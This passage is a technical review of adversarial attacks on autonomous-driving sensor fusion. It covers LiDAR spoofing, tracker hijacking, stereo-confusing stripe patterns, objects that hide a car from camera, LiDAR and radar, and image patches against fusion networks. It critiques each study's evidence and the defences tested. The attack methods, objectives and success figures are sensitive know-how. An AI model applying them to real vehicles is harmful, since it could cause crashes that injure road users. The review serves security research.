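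These percentages count a car as attackable if any one of many attempts on it succeeds, so they can be much higher than the success rate of a single attempt. If each of 20 independent attempts had a 15 percent chance of success, for example, the car would be attackable 96 percent of the time. An attacker on the road has to choose the number and position of the points without first trying every combination.

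The number and position of the false points do not seem to need precise tuning, though. Success levelled off at about 60 points, and most detectors were vulnerable to points on either side of the car. The attack failed when the false points were very close to the real car, because the detector merged the two into a single object. Hallyburton and colleagues believe that one setting would work against many detectors, but they did not directly test whether a set of false points that fools one detector would also fool another. All seven networks date from 2020 or earlier, and none is a bird's-eye-view fusion model like BEVFusion.

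### Why three defences missed it

Several defences against LiDAR spoofing check for violations of physics. Hallyburton and colleagues tested three of them using false points placed 5 to 16 metres behind the real car.

The CARLO defense counts the laser pulses that seem to pass through a detected object. A real car blocks them, but on open road they pass through a false car and produce LiDAR points behind it. If the false car is behind a real one, the real car blocks the pulses first, so few seem to pass through the false car. Between 92 and 100 percent of the attacks still worked, depending on the detector.

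SVF adds a confidence score to each LiDAR point, computed from a front view of the scene. In that view, the false points fall within the outline of a real car, so the score does little to expose them. SVF requires retraining the detector. Hallyburton and colleagues retrained one LiDAR-only network, PointPillars, and about 90 percent of the attacks still worked.

ShadowCatcher examines an object's shadow, the region behind it that should contain no points. A false car on open road lacks a proper shadow, but one behind a real car can appear to have one because the real car already casts a shadow there. The table gives the results for the four fusion models.

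| Detector | Attacks that still worked with CARLO | Attacks that still worked with ShadowCatcher | Real objects that ShadowCatcher rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frustum ConvNet | 100% | 80.7% | 70.3% |
| Frustum PointNet | 99.8% | 57.8% | 96.9% |
| AVOD | 100% | 84.9% | 72.9% |
| EPNet | 99.9% | 90.5% | 64.4% |

ShadowCatcher stopped the most attacks on Frustum PointNet, but only because it rejected nearly everything there. For all four detectors, it rejected real objects far more often than false ones.

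The test conditions probably explain part of this surprisingly bad result. The code for the three defences was not available, so Hallyburton and colleagues wrote their own versions. They also gave ShadowCatcher the boxes that a detector outputs, whereas its original evaluation used the true boxes. A slightly inaccurate box puts the expected shadow in the wrong place. The figures therefore reflect the difficulty of estimating shadows from noisy boxes as well as the strength of the attack.

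The defence tests did not include false points in front of the real car. CARLO might do better in that case, because pulses would pass through the false object on their way to the real one, which is what CARLO counts.

CARLO also works less well at long range. A car at 30 metres intercepts about one twenty-fifth as many pulses as the same car at 6 metres, so CARLO has much less evidence to count. At 30 metres, it failed even against false points with no real car in line. An attacker can also make CARLO discard a real car as false by adding false points behind it, which look like pulses that went through the car. With 200 random points, this succeeded more than 40 percent of the time for cars 50 metres away.

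Hallyburton and colleagues did not test LIFE, a defence that compares camera and LiDAR data directly. They point out that its developers reported trouble with false points behind or very near real objects.

### From one false box to the brakes

A driving system doesn't usually act on a single frame. It links detections into tracks, which estimate how each object is moving, and it can reject a detection that is too far from where the track predicts. Hallyburton and colleagues added a tracker of this kind to Frustum PointNet. For each new detection, it computes

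$$g = z^T Q^{-1} z$$

where $z$ is the difference between the measured and the predicted position and $Q$ describes how large that difference normally is. The tracker rejects the detection if $g$ exceeds a threshold that 99 percent of genuine detections should stay below.

In one dimension the threshold is about 6.6. If detections typically differ from the predicted position by half a metre, a false one that suddenly appears 7 metres away gives (7/0.5)² = 196, and the tracker rejects it. A shift of 1 metre gives only 4, so the tracker accepts it and moves the track towards the false position. The next shift starts from there, so an attacker who moves the points gradually can drag the track a long way.

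Hallyburton and colleagues tried this in two cases. In the first, the target was a car 35 metres away, as if across a large intersection. They injected ten clusters of 65 points over two seconds, so that the car seemed to accelerate towards the victim. The tracker accepted eight of the resulting detections and predicted a collision in just over a second. In the second, the victim was following another car on a motorway at 25 metres per second. Five clusters within one second made the car in front appear to pull away, which would lead adaptive cruise control to speed up and shorten the real gap. Both tests ended at the tracker's prediction and did not simulate the vehicle's response.

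Hallyburton and colleagues also tested Baidu Apollo. They recorded a simulated drive, inserted false points in front of a real car in the recording, ran Apollo on the altered data and played the resulting commands back in the simulator. Apollo detected a nearby object and made an emergency stop in its lane. The test was open-loop, because the braking could not change the recorded sensor data, but it shows that the false points could get through Apollo's late fusion and tracking and cause braking, at least in one scene.

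The team also tried the attack with real equipment. While the victim's LiDAR stood still, they moved a cluster of false points nearer and farther away, keeping the cluster in line with a real car. A dangerous attack would have to do this to a moving victim, and aiming at a moving LiDAR was still an unsolved problem in 2021.

### A phantom with its own image

The frustum attack works only where the false points can match a real object. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) proposed an attack that needs no such object because it supplies false data to both the camera and the LiDAR. Infrared light, which people cannot see but some cameras record, would create the image of a car or pedestrian, and false LiDAR returns would add a matching cluster of points. Khan and colleagues included a similar simulation in their review of the field.

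The design targets early-fusion systems that attach image features to each LiDAR point. If the false points project onto the false image, the system combines them into one object that appears normal.

Khan and Hasan edited KITTI recordings to represent the outcome of the physical attack, which they did not build. They took cars and pedestrians from other KITTI scenes and added one to each of 400 scenes, as an image patch and a matching cluster of points 20 to 40 metres ahead. The attack succeeded if the detector reported an object of the right class in the intended place with a confidence above 0.5. This happened for 176 of 200 false cars and 166 of 200 false pedestrians, or 85.5 percent overall.

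The average confidence was 0.75 for the cars and 0.56 for the pedestrians, which Khan and Hasan describe as alarmingly high. That description seems too strong for the pedestrians, because the averages include only successful attacks and so could not have been below 0.5.

It is also doubtful that the experiment tested fusion. The detection network was PointPillars, which Hallyburton and colleagues list as LiDAR-only. Khan and Hasan describe it as part of an early-fusion pipeline, but they report no runs with only the false points, with only the image patch, or with the two out of alignment. The points alone could therefore have fooled the detector in 85 percent of scenes, with the patch adding nothing. One of their examples suggests this, since they attribute the detection of a false pedestrian to the injected point cloud and don't mention a change to the image.

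The inserted objects were also convincing because they came from recordings of real scenes. A good detector should report a pedestrian when it receives data recorded from one. The simulation assumes that the attacker has already managed the difficult part, which is producing such data with light on a real road.

That would require precise aim and timing. A pedestrian half a metre wide and 30 metres ahead covers about 12 pixels at a focal length of 700 pixels. An aiming error of one degree in either signal would shift it by about the same amount, enough to put the LiDAR points entirely beside the false image. The signals also have to arrive within the same fusion cycle. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 1.4 metres during one scan of a LiDAR that scans ten times per second. Khan and Hasan add that sunlight weakens the infrared image and that the attacker must estimate the relative positions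 of the victim's camera and LiDAR. They leave all of this to future physical tests.

### Stripes that mislead two cameras

Matching can also go wrong between two sensors of the same kind. A stereo camera takes two images from slightly different positions and works out distance from how far an object shifts between them. For cameras a distance $B$ apart with focal length $F$, an object at distance $Z$ shifts by

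$$d = \frac{FB}{Z}$$

pixels, a quantity called the disparity. With $F = 700$ pixels and cameras 20 centimetres apart, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 14 pixels. This is the distance measurement that a single camera lacks, so a stereo camera could in principle expose a frustum attack.

To find the disparity, the system has to recognize the same spot in both images. For a pixel $x$ in the left image, it compares the surroundings with those of pixel $x - d$ in the right image and chooses the $d$ with the lowest matching cost $C$:

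$$d^*(x) = \arg\min_d C(x, d)$$

Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, explain why repeating patterns cause trouble here. If a pattern repeats every $s$ pixels, then

$$C(x, d) \approx C(x, d + ns)$$

for any whole number $n$, because each stripe looks like the next. With stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, disparities of 10, 14 and 18 pixels fit about equally well. They correspond to distances of 14, 10 and 7.8 metres. Matching a stripe to its neighbour would therefore move the obstacle about 4 metres farther away or 2 metres closer.

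*DoubleStar* (2021) used two bright lights that a depth algorithm mistook for one object, which created a false obstacle close to the camera. Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, instead used simple repeating patterns to change the apparent distance of real obstacles. They trace the weakness to stereo cameras' pixel sampling and calibration. With a ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than it was.

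They also tested a second commercial camera, two widely used matching algorithms and three neural networks. The networks are also vulnerable because they, too, match the two images. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes how such networks extract features, compute and combine matching costs, and then choose a disparity. A pattern that leaves several costs nearly equal makes that choice unreliable.

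Repetition alone doesn't always work, however. In a test by Xing and colleagues, the estimated distance to a plain repeated patch 7 metres away was 7.1 metres, so the attack had almost no effect. The attack worked much better after they optimized the intervals between the repeated textures, and *DepthVanish* reports that the improved patch also misled a commercial Intel RealSense camera. Bhupathiraju and colleagues, by contrast, say that their simple patterns need no adversarial machine learning. The two studies used different neural networks, and Bhupathiraju and colleagues paid attention to sampling and calibration. Either may explain part of the disagreement.

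SGM-DDC, which combines stereo images with LiDAR, is the target in the 2026 study most relevant to vehicles with several kinds of sensor. A pattern on an obstacle causes errors in matching the cameras' images, but LiDAR can still measure the true distance, which a fusion model could use to correct the error. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) states that the same basic vulnerability appeared across the sensors, algorithms and models in the study. The study's abstract gives no separate depth error for SGM-DDC, so it is unclear how much the LiDAR data helped.

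This attack has stronger evidence from driving than the other two. In a real-world test, an attack lasting half a second triggered emergency braking in a popular autonomous driving framework. In a driving test described by the University of Florida, the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of the vehicle appear closer than it was. Bhupathiraju and colleagues also showed the attack in a driving simulator at speeds up to 40 kilometres per hour. At that speed, a car travels about 5.6 metres in half a second, so the pattern only has to mislead the cameras briefly.

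Bhupathiraju and colleagues report that existing defences did not stop the attack. They propose one that uses the similarity scores from the matching step to find and suppress false depths. This is sensible because several nearly equal scores are a sign that the system is choosing between stripes. But if the system discards the stereo measurement, it still needs another source for the distance to the obstacle.

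Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, considers the ambiguity a safety problem as well as a security problem, because the stripes of an ordinary fence can cause the same error without an attacker.

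## One object against camera, LiDAR and radar

The roof objects and the deformed cone of 2021 targeted only cameras and LiDAR, and Cao and colleagues suggested adding radar as a defence. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) attacked a system with all three sensors in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, which they present as the first study of such systems. In road tests, two small objects hid a stationary car from a test vehicle's camera, LiDAR and radar in 90 percent of the recorded frames.

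### Why radar should have helped

Automotive radar usually works at about 77 gigahertz, where the wavelength is roughly 4 millimetres, more than 4,000 times that of a typical LiDAR's infrared light. A coloured pattern that misleads a camera network does not affect radar. According to Zhu and colleagues, the radar processing in existing fusion systems also uses no neural network, so an attacker can't exploit a network's mistakes there.

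In one of their experiments, they placed a textured object, much like the one that Tu and colleagues designed, on car roofs in 100 scenes from KITTI. The camera then detected the car in only 1 percent of scenes and LiDAR in 51 percent, but radar detected it in all of them. With radar, a system that accepts a detection from any source would have detected the car in every scene.

Earlier attacks on radar transmitted false signals, which is difficult to do on a road. Some required synchronization to less than a nanosecond. Radar times a radio wave's trip out and back, so an error of one nanosecond moves a false object by 15 centimetres. Researchers had often connected their transmitter to the victim's radar with a cable, or kept both still. Zhu and colleagues avoided the problem by weakening the real echo instead of transmitting a signal.

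### How the echo disappears

The radar sends out a wave whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the radar is transmitting at a higher frequency, and the difference between the two frequencies grows with the object's distance. A Fourier transform, which separates a signal into its frequencies, turns this difference into a peak:

$$f(d) \approx A_r\,\delta(d - d^*)$$

Here $d^*$ is the object's distance, $A_r$ depends on the energy of the echo, and $\delta$ is a spike at zero. Trees, buildings and lamp posts produce peaks too, so the radar discards every peak below a threshold that it estimates from the background noise. If the threshold were very low, the car would keep braking for false alarms.

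An attacker can therefore hide a car by pushing its peak below the threshold, without removing the echo completely. A smooth reflecting surface in front of part of the car can do this. The wave barely penetrates the surface and bounces off it much as light bounces off a mirror, so a surface at the right angle sends it away from the radar. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2023), in *TileMask*, an earlier study of radar alone, modelled the amplitude that returns as

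$$A_r = \epsilon A_i \exp\left(-\frac{\theta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $A_i$ is the transmitted amplitude, $\theta$ is the angle between the strongest reflection and the direction back to the radar, and $\epsilon$ and $\sigma$ depend on the surface. Suppose $\sigma$ is 10 degrees. Turning the surface by 10 degrees turns the reflection by 20, and the returning amplitude falls to exp(−2), or about 14 percent of its maximum.

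The surface doesn't have to cover the whole car, because some parts of a car reflect far more energy than others. For example, if the car produces a peak of 12 and two small areas contribute 8 of that, blocking those areas leaves a peak of 4, ignoring interference between the echoes. If the detection threshold is 5, the radar misses the car. Measuring speed doesn't prevent this, because the radar derives the speed from the same echo.

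*TileMask* reported a 93 percent success rate against radar detectors that use neural networks. The 2025 survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* cautions that the method may fail against radars without them. The 2024 attack targets the threshold that both the conventional design and the attack's test vehicle use.

The same object also carries a colour pattern that lowers the camera network's confidence in the car. For LiDAR, it blocks some of the car's points and adds its own where they mislead the network. Most of the car remains in the image and the point cloud, so a better network could in principle still find it, but in the radar data the car's peak drops to the background level. The sensors use very different wavelengths, but an object in front of the car can interfere with all three because each needs a line of sight to the car.

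### The objective

The attacker chooses the number of objects $N$ and their properties $P$, which are their sizes, locations, orientations and colours, by solving

$$\min_{N,P}\ M(X_c, X_l, X_r) + \alpha N + \beta A \quad \text{subject to} \quad X_s = T_s(N,P)\ \text{ for } s = c, l, r$$

$M$ is the fused system's confidence that the target car is there, and $A$ is the total area of the objects. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ penalize more conspicuous attacks. If $\alpha$ is 0.05, for instance, a third object is worth adding only if it lowers the confidence by more than 0.05 plus the penalty for its area.

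The constraints require the camera, LiDAR and radar data $X_c$, $X_l$ and $X_r$ to come from the same objects in the same places. Each function $T_s$ simulates one sensor. The camera and LiDAR simulations use rendering and ray casting, as in the roof attack. The radar simulation divides every surface into small triangles and adds up the signals they reflect.

For late fusion, Zhu and colleagues minimize the sum of the three separate confidences, as MSF-ADV did with two. Conventional radar has no confidence score, so they constructed one from the height of the peak and the threshold $f_t$:

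$$M_r = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(f_t - f(d^*)\right)}$$

A peak at the threshold scores 0.5, one 2 units higher scores 0.88, and one 2 units lower scores 0.12, so the score measures the optimization's progress toward hiding the car.

For feature-level fusion and cascaded models, the attack minimizes the confidence of the final output instead.

### Choosing where the objects go

Gradient descent can't solve the whole problem, because the number of objects must be a whole number and the LiDAR network sorts points into cells. MSF-ADV approximated this sorting with a smooth function. Zhu and colleagues instead looked for object properties they could optimize separately. In 100 KITTI scenes, they varied one property at a time and recorded the gap between each detector's highest and lowest confidence.

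| Detector | Location | Size | Orientation | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.15 | no effect |
| camera | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.12 | large effect (not measured) |
| radar | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.65 | no effect |

Location strongly affects all three detectors. Once it is fixed, the attacker can use orientation mainly against radar and colour against the camera, with little effect on LiDAR. Denting the MSF-ADV cone doesn't let the attacker target sensors separately in this way.

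The method therefore chooses the locations first, using an evolutionary search that keeps and varies the best candidates. The search favours places where an object lowers the LiDAR network's confidence, places in front of the car's strongest radar reflectors, and places where the camera network is most sensitive to changed pixels. The method then adjusts the objects' colours and orientations by gradient descent and removes parts that contribute little. To keep the car hidden as the victim approaches, it sums the objective over many simulated distances, with small random errors in the objects' positions and angles.

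The choice of location was essential. On the KITTI scenes, the full method hid the car from all three sources 94 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent when the locations were random and the later steps were the same. A genetic algorithm that optimized everything at once succeeded 34 percent of the time.

### The road tests

The test vehicle was a Lincoln MKZ sedan with a camera, a LiDAR and a 77-gigahertz radar. It used YOLOv3 for images, PointPillars for point clouds and conventional radar processing. The team drove it towards a stationary Honda sedan in two different scenes, starting 30 metres away and ending 5 metres away. Drones held the two objects near the Honda. In another test, the team attached two objects disguised as advertising to the Honda.

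| Test | Frames | LiDAR detected the car | Camera detected the car | Radar detected the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before the drone test | 343 | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| objects held by drones | 351 | 4% | 7% | 0% |
| before the test with signs | 161 | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| objects attached to the car | 138 | 6% | 1% | 0% |

Zhu and colleagues counted the attack as successful in a frame only if no sensor detected the car. The attack succeeded in 90 percent of frames in the drone test. The camera was the hardest sensor to mislead in that test, and LiDAR was the hardest when the objects were on the car, but the differences are small. Radar, which was meant to make the system harder to attack, never detected the car in either test.

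The car was hidden for most of the approach, although the paper describes it as continuously hidden. No source detected it in any frame between 30 and 15 metres. At least one source detected it in 5 percent of frames between 15 and 10 metres, and in 24 percent between 10 and 5 metres.

Those late detections could prevent a crash, depending on the car's speed and its tracker. At 25 miles per hour, the braking distance is 7 metres, so a reliable detection at 10 metres could still be early enough. However, trackers usually ignore an object until it has been detected several times. At 20 miles per hour, the car takes about 0.56 seconds to go from 10 metres to 5 metres from the object. At ten frames per second, that gives five or six frames and, on average, only one or two detections.

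Zhu and colleagues passed the perception results to the planner in Baidu Apollo. The planned drive ended 8 metres behind the Honda without the attack, but the car collided in both scenes when the attack was used. No real car crashed, and the test did not use Apollo's own perception.

The attack worked about equally well at 5, 10, 15 and 20 miles per hour, with the system detecting the car in 7 to 11 percent of frames. It made little difference whether the approach was from slightly to the left or right, or whether another vehicle was passing by. The attack also still worked when the drones' placement errors were somewhat larger than usual.

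### Leaving a source out

The roof object failed against the three-sensor system because the object did not target radar and the system accepted a detection from any source. A learned fusion model may give radar so little weight that the detection fails even when the radar data is correct.

Zhu and colleagues also attacked six learned fusion models on the KITTI scenes. KITTI contains no radar recordings, so they simulated the radar signals from its point clouds. All six models detected every target car before the attack. To estimate which sensors each model depended on, they optimized location, colour and orientation separately and compared how much each optimization lowered the model's confidence. The shares in the table add up to 1.

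| Model | Sensors | Car detected under attack | Location (LiDAR) | Colour (camera) | Orientation (radar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | camera, LiDAR | 8% | 0.81 | 0.19 | – |
| CRF-Net | camera, radar | 4% | – | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| RadarNet | LiDAR, radar | 2% | 0.90 | – | 0.10 |
| LFusion | camera, radar | 0% | – | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| RRPN | camera, radar | 0% | – | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| HD-FPNet | camera, LiDAR, radar | 10% | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.09 |

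RRPN is a cascaded model that uses radar to propose where to look, so nearly all of the effect came through radar. HD-FPNet is the only one of the six with all three sensors, and it relied mostly on the camera. The shares were much more even for WBFusion, a late-fusion method, at 0.37 for LiDAR, 0.35 for the camera and 0.28 for radar. Zhu and colleagues conclude that WBFusion is more robust because an attacker may have to mislead all three sources.

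The LiDAR shares are probably too high, because Zhu and colleagues treat a change of location as an attack on LiDAR, while their measurements show that location affects the camera and radar at least as much. BEVFusion's LiDAR share of 0.81 may therefore include some damage through the camera. Still, Cui and colleagues also found BEVFusion more vulnerable through LiDAR.

### How far the result extends

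Road tests with all three sensors are rare. Khan and colleagues found real-world tests in only 15 of the 48 studies they reviewed, and their table lists no other attack on camera, LiDAR and radar together. They say real-world tests are scarce partly because closed tracks and instrumented cars are expensive, and partly because outside researchers can rarely examine the fusion methods in commercial systems.

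*UB researchers find vulnerabilities in safety of AI in driverless cars* (Kaiser, 2024) describes the Lincoln as one of several vehicles that the University at Buffalo uses for such tests. It has the same basic kinds of sensors as many commercial vehicles, and its radar works in the usual frequency band. But a commercial vehicle may have several cameras, LiDARs and radars with overlapping views, and a surface angled to deflect one radar's signal may reflect another's straight back. The attack was white-box and used YOLOv3 (2018) and PointPillars (2019), so the results don't show how well the objects would work against newer or unknown networks.

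The 351 frames are also less evidence than they appear to be. At ten frames per second, they would amount to about a dozen approaches at 20 miles per hour, or only three at 5 miles per hour. Consecutive frames show nearly the same view, and all of them come from two scenes that the attacker had selected and simulated beforehand. Choosing the scenes in advance fits the threat, since an attacker needs only one suitable road, but the results don't show how often the attack would succeed elsewhere.

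Zhu and colleagues report no tests at night or in rain or fog, the conditions in which radar should be most useful. Bad weather would not necessarily weaken the attack. Fog could make the colour pattern less effective, but it would also make the car harder for the camera to detect, and the reflecting surface would still deflect the radar signal.

Another limitation is that the tests started 30 metres away. Radar reaches much farther, so a real vehicle might have detected the car and begun tracking it long before the objects had any effect. Its tracker would then have to drop a car it was already tracking, which is different from never detecting it. The tests also did not include a moving target, for which the radar's speed measurements would be more useful.

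As a defence, Zhu and colleagues identified locations where an added object does the most harm and retrained the system to be less sensitive to objects there, using 6,851 vehicles from KITTI. The attack's success rate fell from 94 to 50 percent, so half of the cars still disappeared from all three sources. The retrained system still detected every car when there was no attack. Retraining can help a network use the parts of a car that remain visible, but it can't recover a missing radar echo.

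*A Survey on Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces Towards Practical Deployments* (2025) argues that radar systems should no longer treat all reflections as natural. It recommends checking whether an object remains consistent over time and across viewpoints, frequencies and sensors. Against this attack, adding a second viewpoint seems more promising than changing the frequency, which would probably do little because a smooth reflecting surface works across the whole band that automotive radars use.

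No independent team seems to have repeated the road test. A 2026 poster by Zhu and colleagues presents the same attack without new results. Zhou and colleagues published camera-radar measurements that year but left simultaneous attacks on both sensors to future work.

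## Whether every sensor has to be attacked

Zhu and colleagues had to hide their car from three sensors because the test vehicle accepted a detection from any one of them. Other fused systems can fail when an attacker misleads only some of their sources. Some fusion rules can, within limits, recover the truth from the remaining sources, but most of the trained networks tested so far did not.

### What a fusion rule can recover

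Suppose an attack hides a car ahead from the camera, but LiDAR reports it. Now suppose the road is empty and the camera correctly reports nothing, but an attack makes LiDAR report a car. A rule that uses only these reports receives the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer, which will be wrong in one of them. With a third source, a majority vote is right in both cases, provided that at most one source gives a false report and each can detect the car on its own. With only two sources, the designer has to choose between protecting against hidden objects and protecting against false ones, or use more information, such as earlier frames.

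Some fusion methods do use more information. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) proposed one that monitors asymmetries between the sensors' data and combines LiDAR tracks with detections from a single camera. The paper reported that this method significantly lowered the success rate of attacks. The 2023 preprint of *Fusion Is Not Enough* notes that older methods such as the Kalman filter, which weights each measurement by its expected error, have also resisted spoofing. Neither result guarantees protection, since the tracker that Hallyburton and colleagues tested accepted false positions as long as they moved gradually.

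Fusion can also fail when every sensor records correct data. In 2025, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues introduced DejaVu, an attack that delays sensor streams on the car's internal network. They found that small misalignments in time severely degraded camera-LiDAR perception. If another car 4 metres long approaches at 20 metres per second and one stream is 0.1 seconds late, the positions from the two sensors differ by 2 metres, and their bounding boxes have an IoU of only one third.

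A feature-level network has no explicit rule for disagreements at all. *Fusion Is Not Enough* illustrates the problem with a single layer, in which each fused feature $c_i$ is a weighted sum of image features $a_j$ and LiDAR features $b_j$:

$$c_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j + \sum_j v_{ij}\,b_j$$

If an attack on the image shifts $a_1$ by $\Delta$, the fused feature becomes $c_i + w_{i1}\Delta$. With a weight of 0.5 and a shift of 2, the fused feature moves by 1, however accurate the LiDAR data are. Later layers could in principle learn to discount image features that conflict with the LiDAR data, but ordinary training probably does little to teach this because its data contain few such conflicts.

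### A patch for the camera alone

*Fusion Is Not Enough*, a 2024 machine-learning conference paper by researchers at Purdue University and two other institutions, describes attacks on fusion models. The attacks use printed patterns, called patches, that change the camera image but leave the LiDAR data clean.

They chose the camera because a patch is cheap, even though LiDAR contributes more to detection. One of their targets, MIT's BEVFusion model, has a mean average precision of 0.333 with only cameras, 0.576 with only LiDAR and 0.664 with both. This measure averages the precision scores for different kinds of object. Random noise in the LiDAR data also harmed the fusion models more than random noise in the images.

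The attack has two stages. The first finds out which parts of the image are worth attacking. It optimizes a perturbation $p$ of the whole image together with a mask $M$, whose values between 0 and 1 set how much of the perturbation shows at each place:

$$x' = x \odot (1-M) + p \odot M, \qquad \min_{p,\,M}\ \text{mean}\big(f(x', l)^2\big) + \lambda\,\text{mean}(M^2)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $l$ the unchanged LiDAR data, $f$ the list of detection scores, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The term with $\lambda$ penalizes every visible part of the perturbation. The mask therefore stays high only where changing the image lowers the scores enough to outweigh the penalty, so the finished mask shows where in the image the model is vulnerable.

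The researchers called a model object-sensitive if its mask was, on average, more than three times as strong on objects as on the background, and globally sensitive otherwise. The distinction determines where a patch can work. In the second stage, they fixed the patch's position, either on the road or on the back of a target car, and optimized only its pattern. They projected the pattern into many recorded frames, varied its brightness and colour, and lowered the average squared score.

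The tests covered six fusion models and the camera-only BEVFormer, using nuScenes recordings. Two of the fusion models, from different groups, are named BEVFusion. The table gives the values before and after each attack.

| Model | Patch on the road: mean average precision | Patch on a car: that car's detection score |
|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.758 → 0.759 | 0.655 → 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 → 0.808 | 0.658 → 0.110 |
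| UVTR | 0.850 → 0.862 | 0.894 → 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 → 0.716 | 0.734 → 0.177 |
| BEVFusion (MIT) | 0.886 → 0.553 | 0.714 → 0.219 |
| BEVFusion (PKU) | 0.824 → 0.353 | 0.712 → 0.168 |
| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.519 → 0.514 | 0.955 → 0.095 |

The patch covered about a ninth of the car's rear and pushed the average score below 0.3, the researchers' threshold for a detection, in all seven models. LiDAR still recorded the car normally. TransFusion's score fell by 89 percent, almost as much as the 90 percent drop for the camera-only BEVFormer, so the clean LiDAR data gave the target car almost no protection in TransFusion. This is strong evidence against the claim that trained networks recover from one false source.

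The patch on the road harmed only the two BEVFusion models, which were also the only globally sensitive ones. In the PKU version, average precision for pedestrians dropped from 0.990 to 0.242, although the patch was on the ground. The researchers attribute this to the network that processes the images. Both BEVFusion models use a transformer, which relates distant parts of an image to each other, while most of the others use a convolutional network, which works on small neighbourhoods. When the researchers retrained the MIT version with a convolutional network, its weak spots shifted towards the objects. The fusion step may therefore matter less here than the choice of image network.

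The evidence covers seven models but few scenes. All the road-patch results in the table come from one intersection where the car was waiting at a traffic light. The researchers optimized the patch on the first half of that recording and tested it on the second. The table's results for the patch on a car come from a single target vehicle. In a driving simulator, a road patch at another intersection cut the PKU version's average precision for pedestrians from 0.457 to 0.184. The road patch also lost its effect quickly with distance, cutting mean average precision by 71 percent at 8.5 metres but by less than 1 percent at 10. For a physical test, the researchers photographed three pedestrians beside a printed patch and replaced 30 nuScenes camera images with the photographs. The pedestrians' average score fell from 0.67 to 0.22. The LiDAR data still came from the original recording, which was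 made without the patch.

### False points with an untouched image

In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023) left the image unchanged and added a few LiDAR points above a car's roof to hide the car from MVX-Net, a feature-level fusion model.

To keep the points within reach of a laser attack, they followed three physical rules. Each laser pulse can produce at most one point, the points have to lie at the LiDAR's fixed vertical angles, and all of them have to fall within 10 degrees horizontally. The optimization therefore changes only how far along its ray each point lies. It lowers

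$$L = \sum_b \text{IoU}(b, b^*)\,\log s_b$$

over the boxes $b$ that overlap the car's true box $b^*$ and have a score $s_b$ above 0.1. The slope with respect to the score is IoU/$s_b$. For a box with an IoU of 0.8, that is about 0.9 at a score of 0.9 and 4 at a score of 0.2, so the pressure increases as the box gets weaker, until it falls below 0.1 and drops out of the sum. Tu and colleagues' loss for the roof object does the opposite and presses hardest on confident boxes.

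The attack hid 39 of 100 cars in the KITTI dataset with 20 added points, and 99 with 200. The gains slowed after about 100 points. Distant cars were easier to hide because they return fewer LiDAR points.

The design of MVX-Net helps explain why it missed these cars even when the image was clean. The model projects each LiDAR point into the image and attaches the image features at that location to the point. Image information enters the detector only through LiDAR points, so the model cannot detect a car from the image alone. A false point above the roof probably also picks up features of the sky or the buildings behind the car.

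Yang and colleagues obtained these white-box results on stored data and did not inject any points with a real laser. Their search restarted from new random positions and stopped at the first success, which favours the attacker. They report no comparison with randomly placed points, so some of the effect may come from having any clutter on the roof, as it did with the plain sphere in the 2021 tests.

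MVX-Net is not an isolated case. The frustum attack also fooled fusion models by changing only LiDAR data.

### Attacking one source, then both

To measure what attacking a second sensor adds, researchers need four results for the same model: with clean data, with only the camera attacked, with only LiDAR attacked, and with both attacked. *Probing Vulnerabilities of Vision-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems* comes close to providing all four for DAL, a bird's-eye-view detector that fuses camera and LiDAR data. Researchers from the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Virginia Tech attacked DAL with a patch on the backs of vehicles and an object on top of them. They optimized the object's shape with a version of MSF-ADV. They also tested three other detectors, all on data from a driving simulator.

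| Model | Data attacked | Average precision for cars | Average precision for pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet (camera) | none | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| BEVDet (camera) | image | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BEVDet4D (camera, several frames) | latest frame | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| BEVDet4D (camera, several frames) | all frames | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DAL (camera and LiDAR) | all camera frames | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| DAL (camera and LiDAR) | all camera frames and LiDAR | 0.00 | 0.00 |
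| BEVFormer | none | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| BEVFormer | sample built for another model | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Attacking both of DAL's sources removed every detection, while attacking only the images left the model about as accurate as an unattacked BEVDet. This is the clearest sign in these studies that a fused network can withstand an attack on one source but fail when the attacker also targets another.

However, the study doesn't report DAL's score on clean data or under an attack on LiDAR alone. Without the clean score, it is unclear how much damage the image attack did. Without the LiDAR score, it is unclear whether the patch added anything. If the object on the roof could have reduced the score to zero by itself, the result would only show that the LiDAR branch is weak. The researchers conclude that an attacker has to attack every input to succeed completely, but their figures don't rule out the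 possibility that attacking LiDAR was enough.

The BEVDet4D results show the same pattern over time. The model combines the current image with features from the previous frame, and it still detected some objects when an attack changed only the latest frame. Earlier frames work much like an extra source, though a physical object used in an attack is likely to appear in them too.

BEVFormer's average precision for cars fell by about 70 percent under an attack built for a different model, which suggests strong transfer. The type of attack is less clear. According to the text, the researchers built the sample with BEVDet4D, which takes only images, but the table lists it as a camera-LiDAR attack. According to the abstract, samples built for DAL also transfer to BEVFusion, but the paper gives no figures for this.

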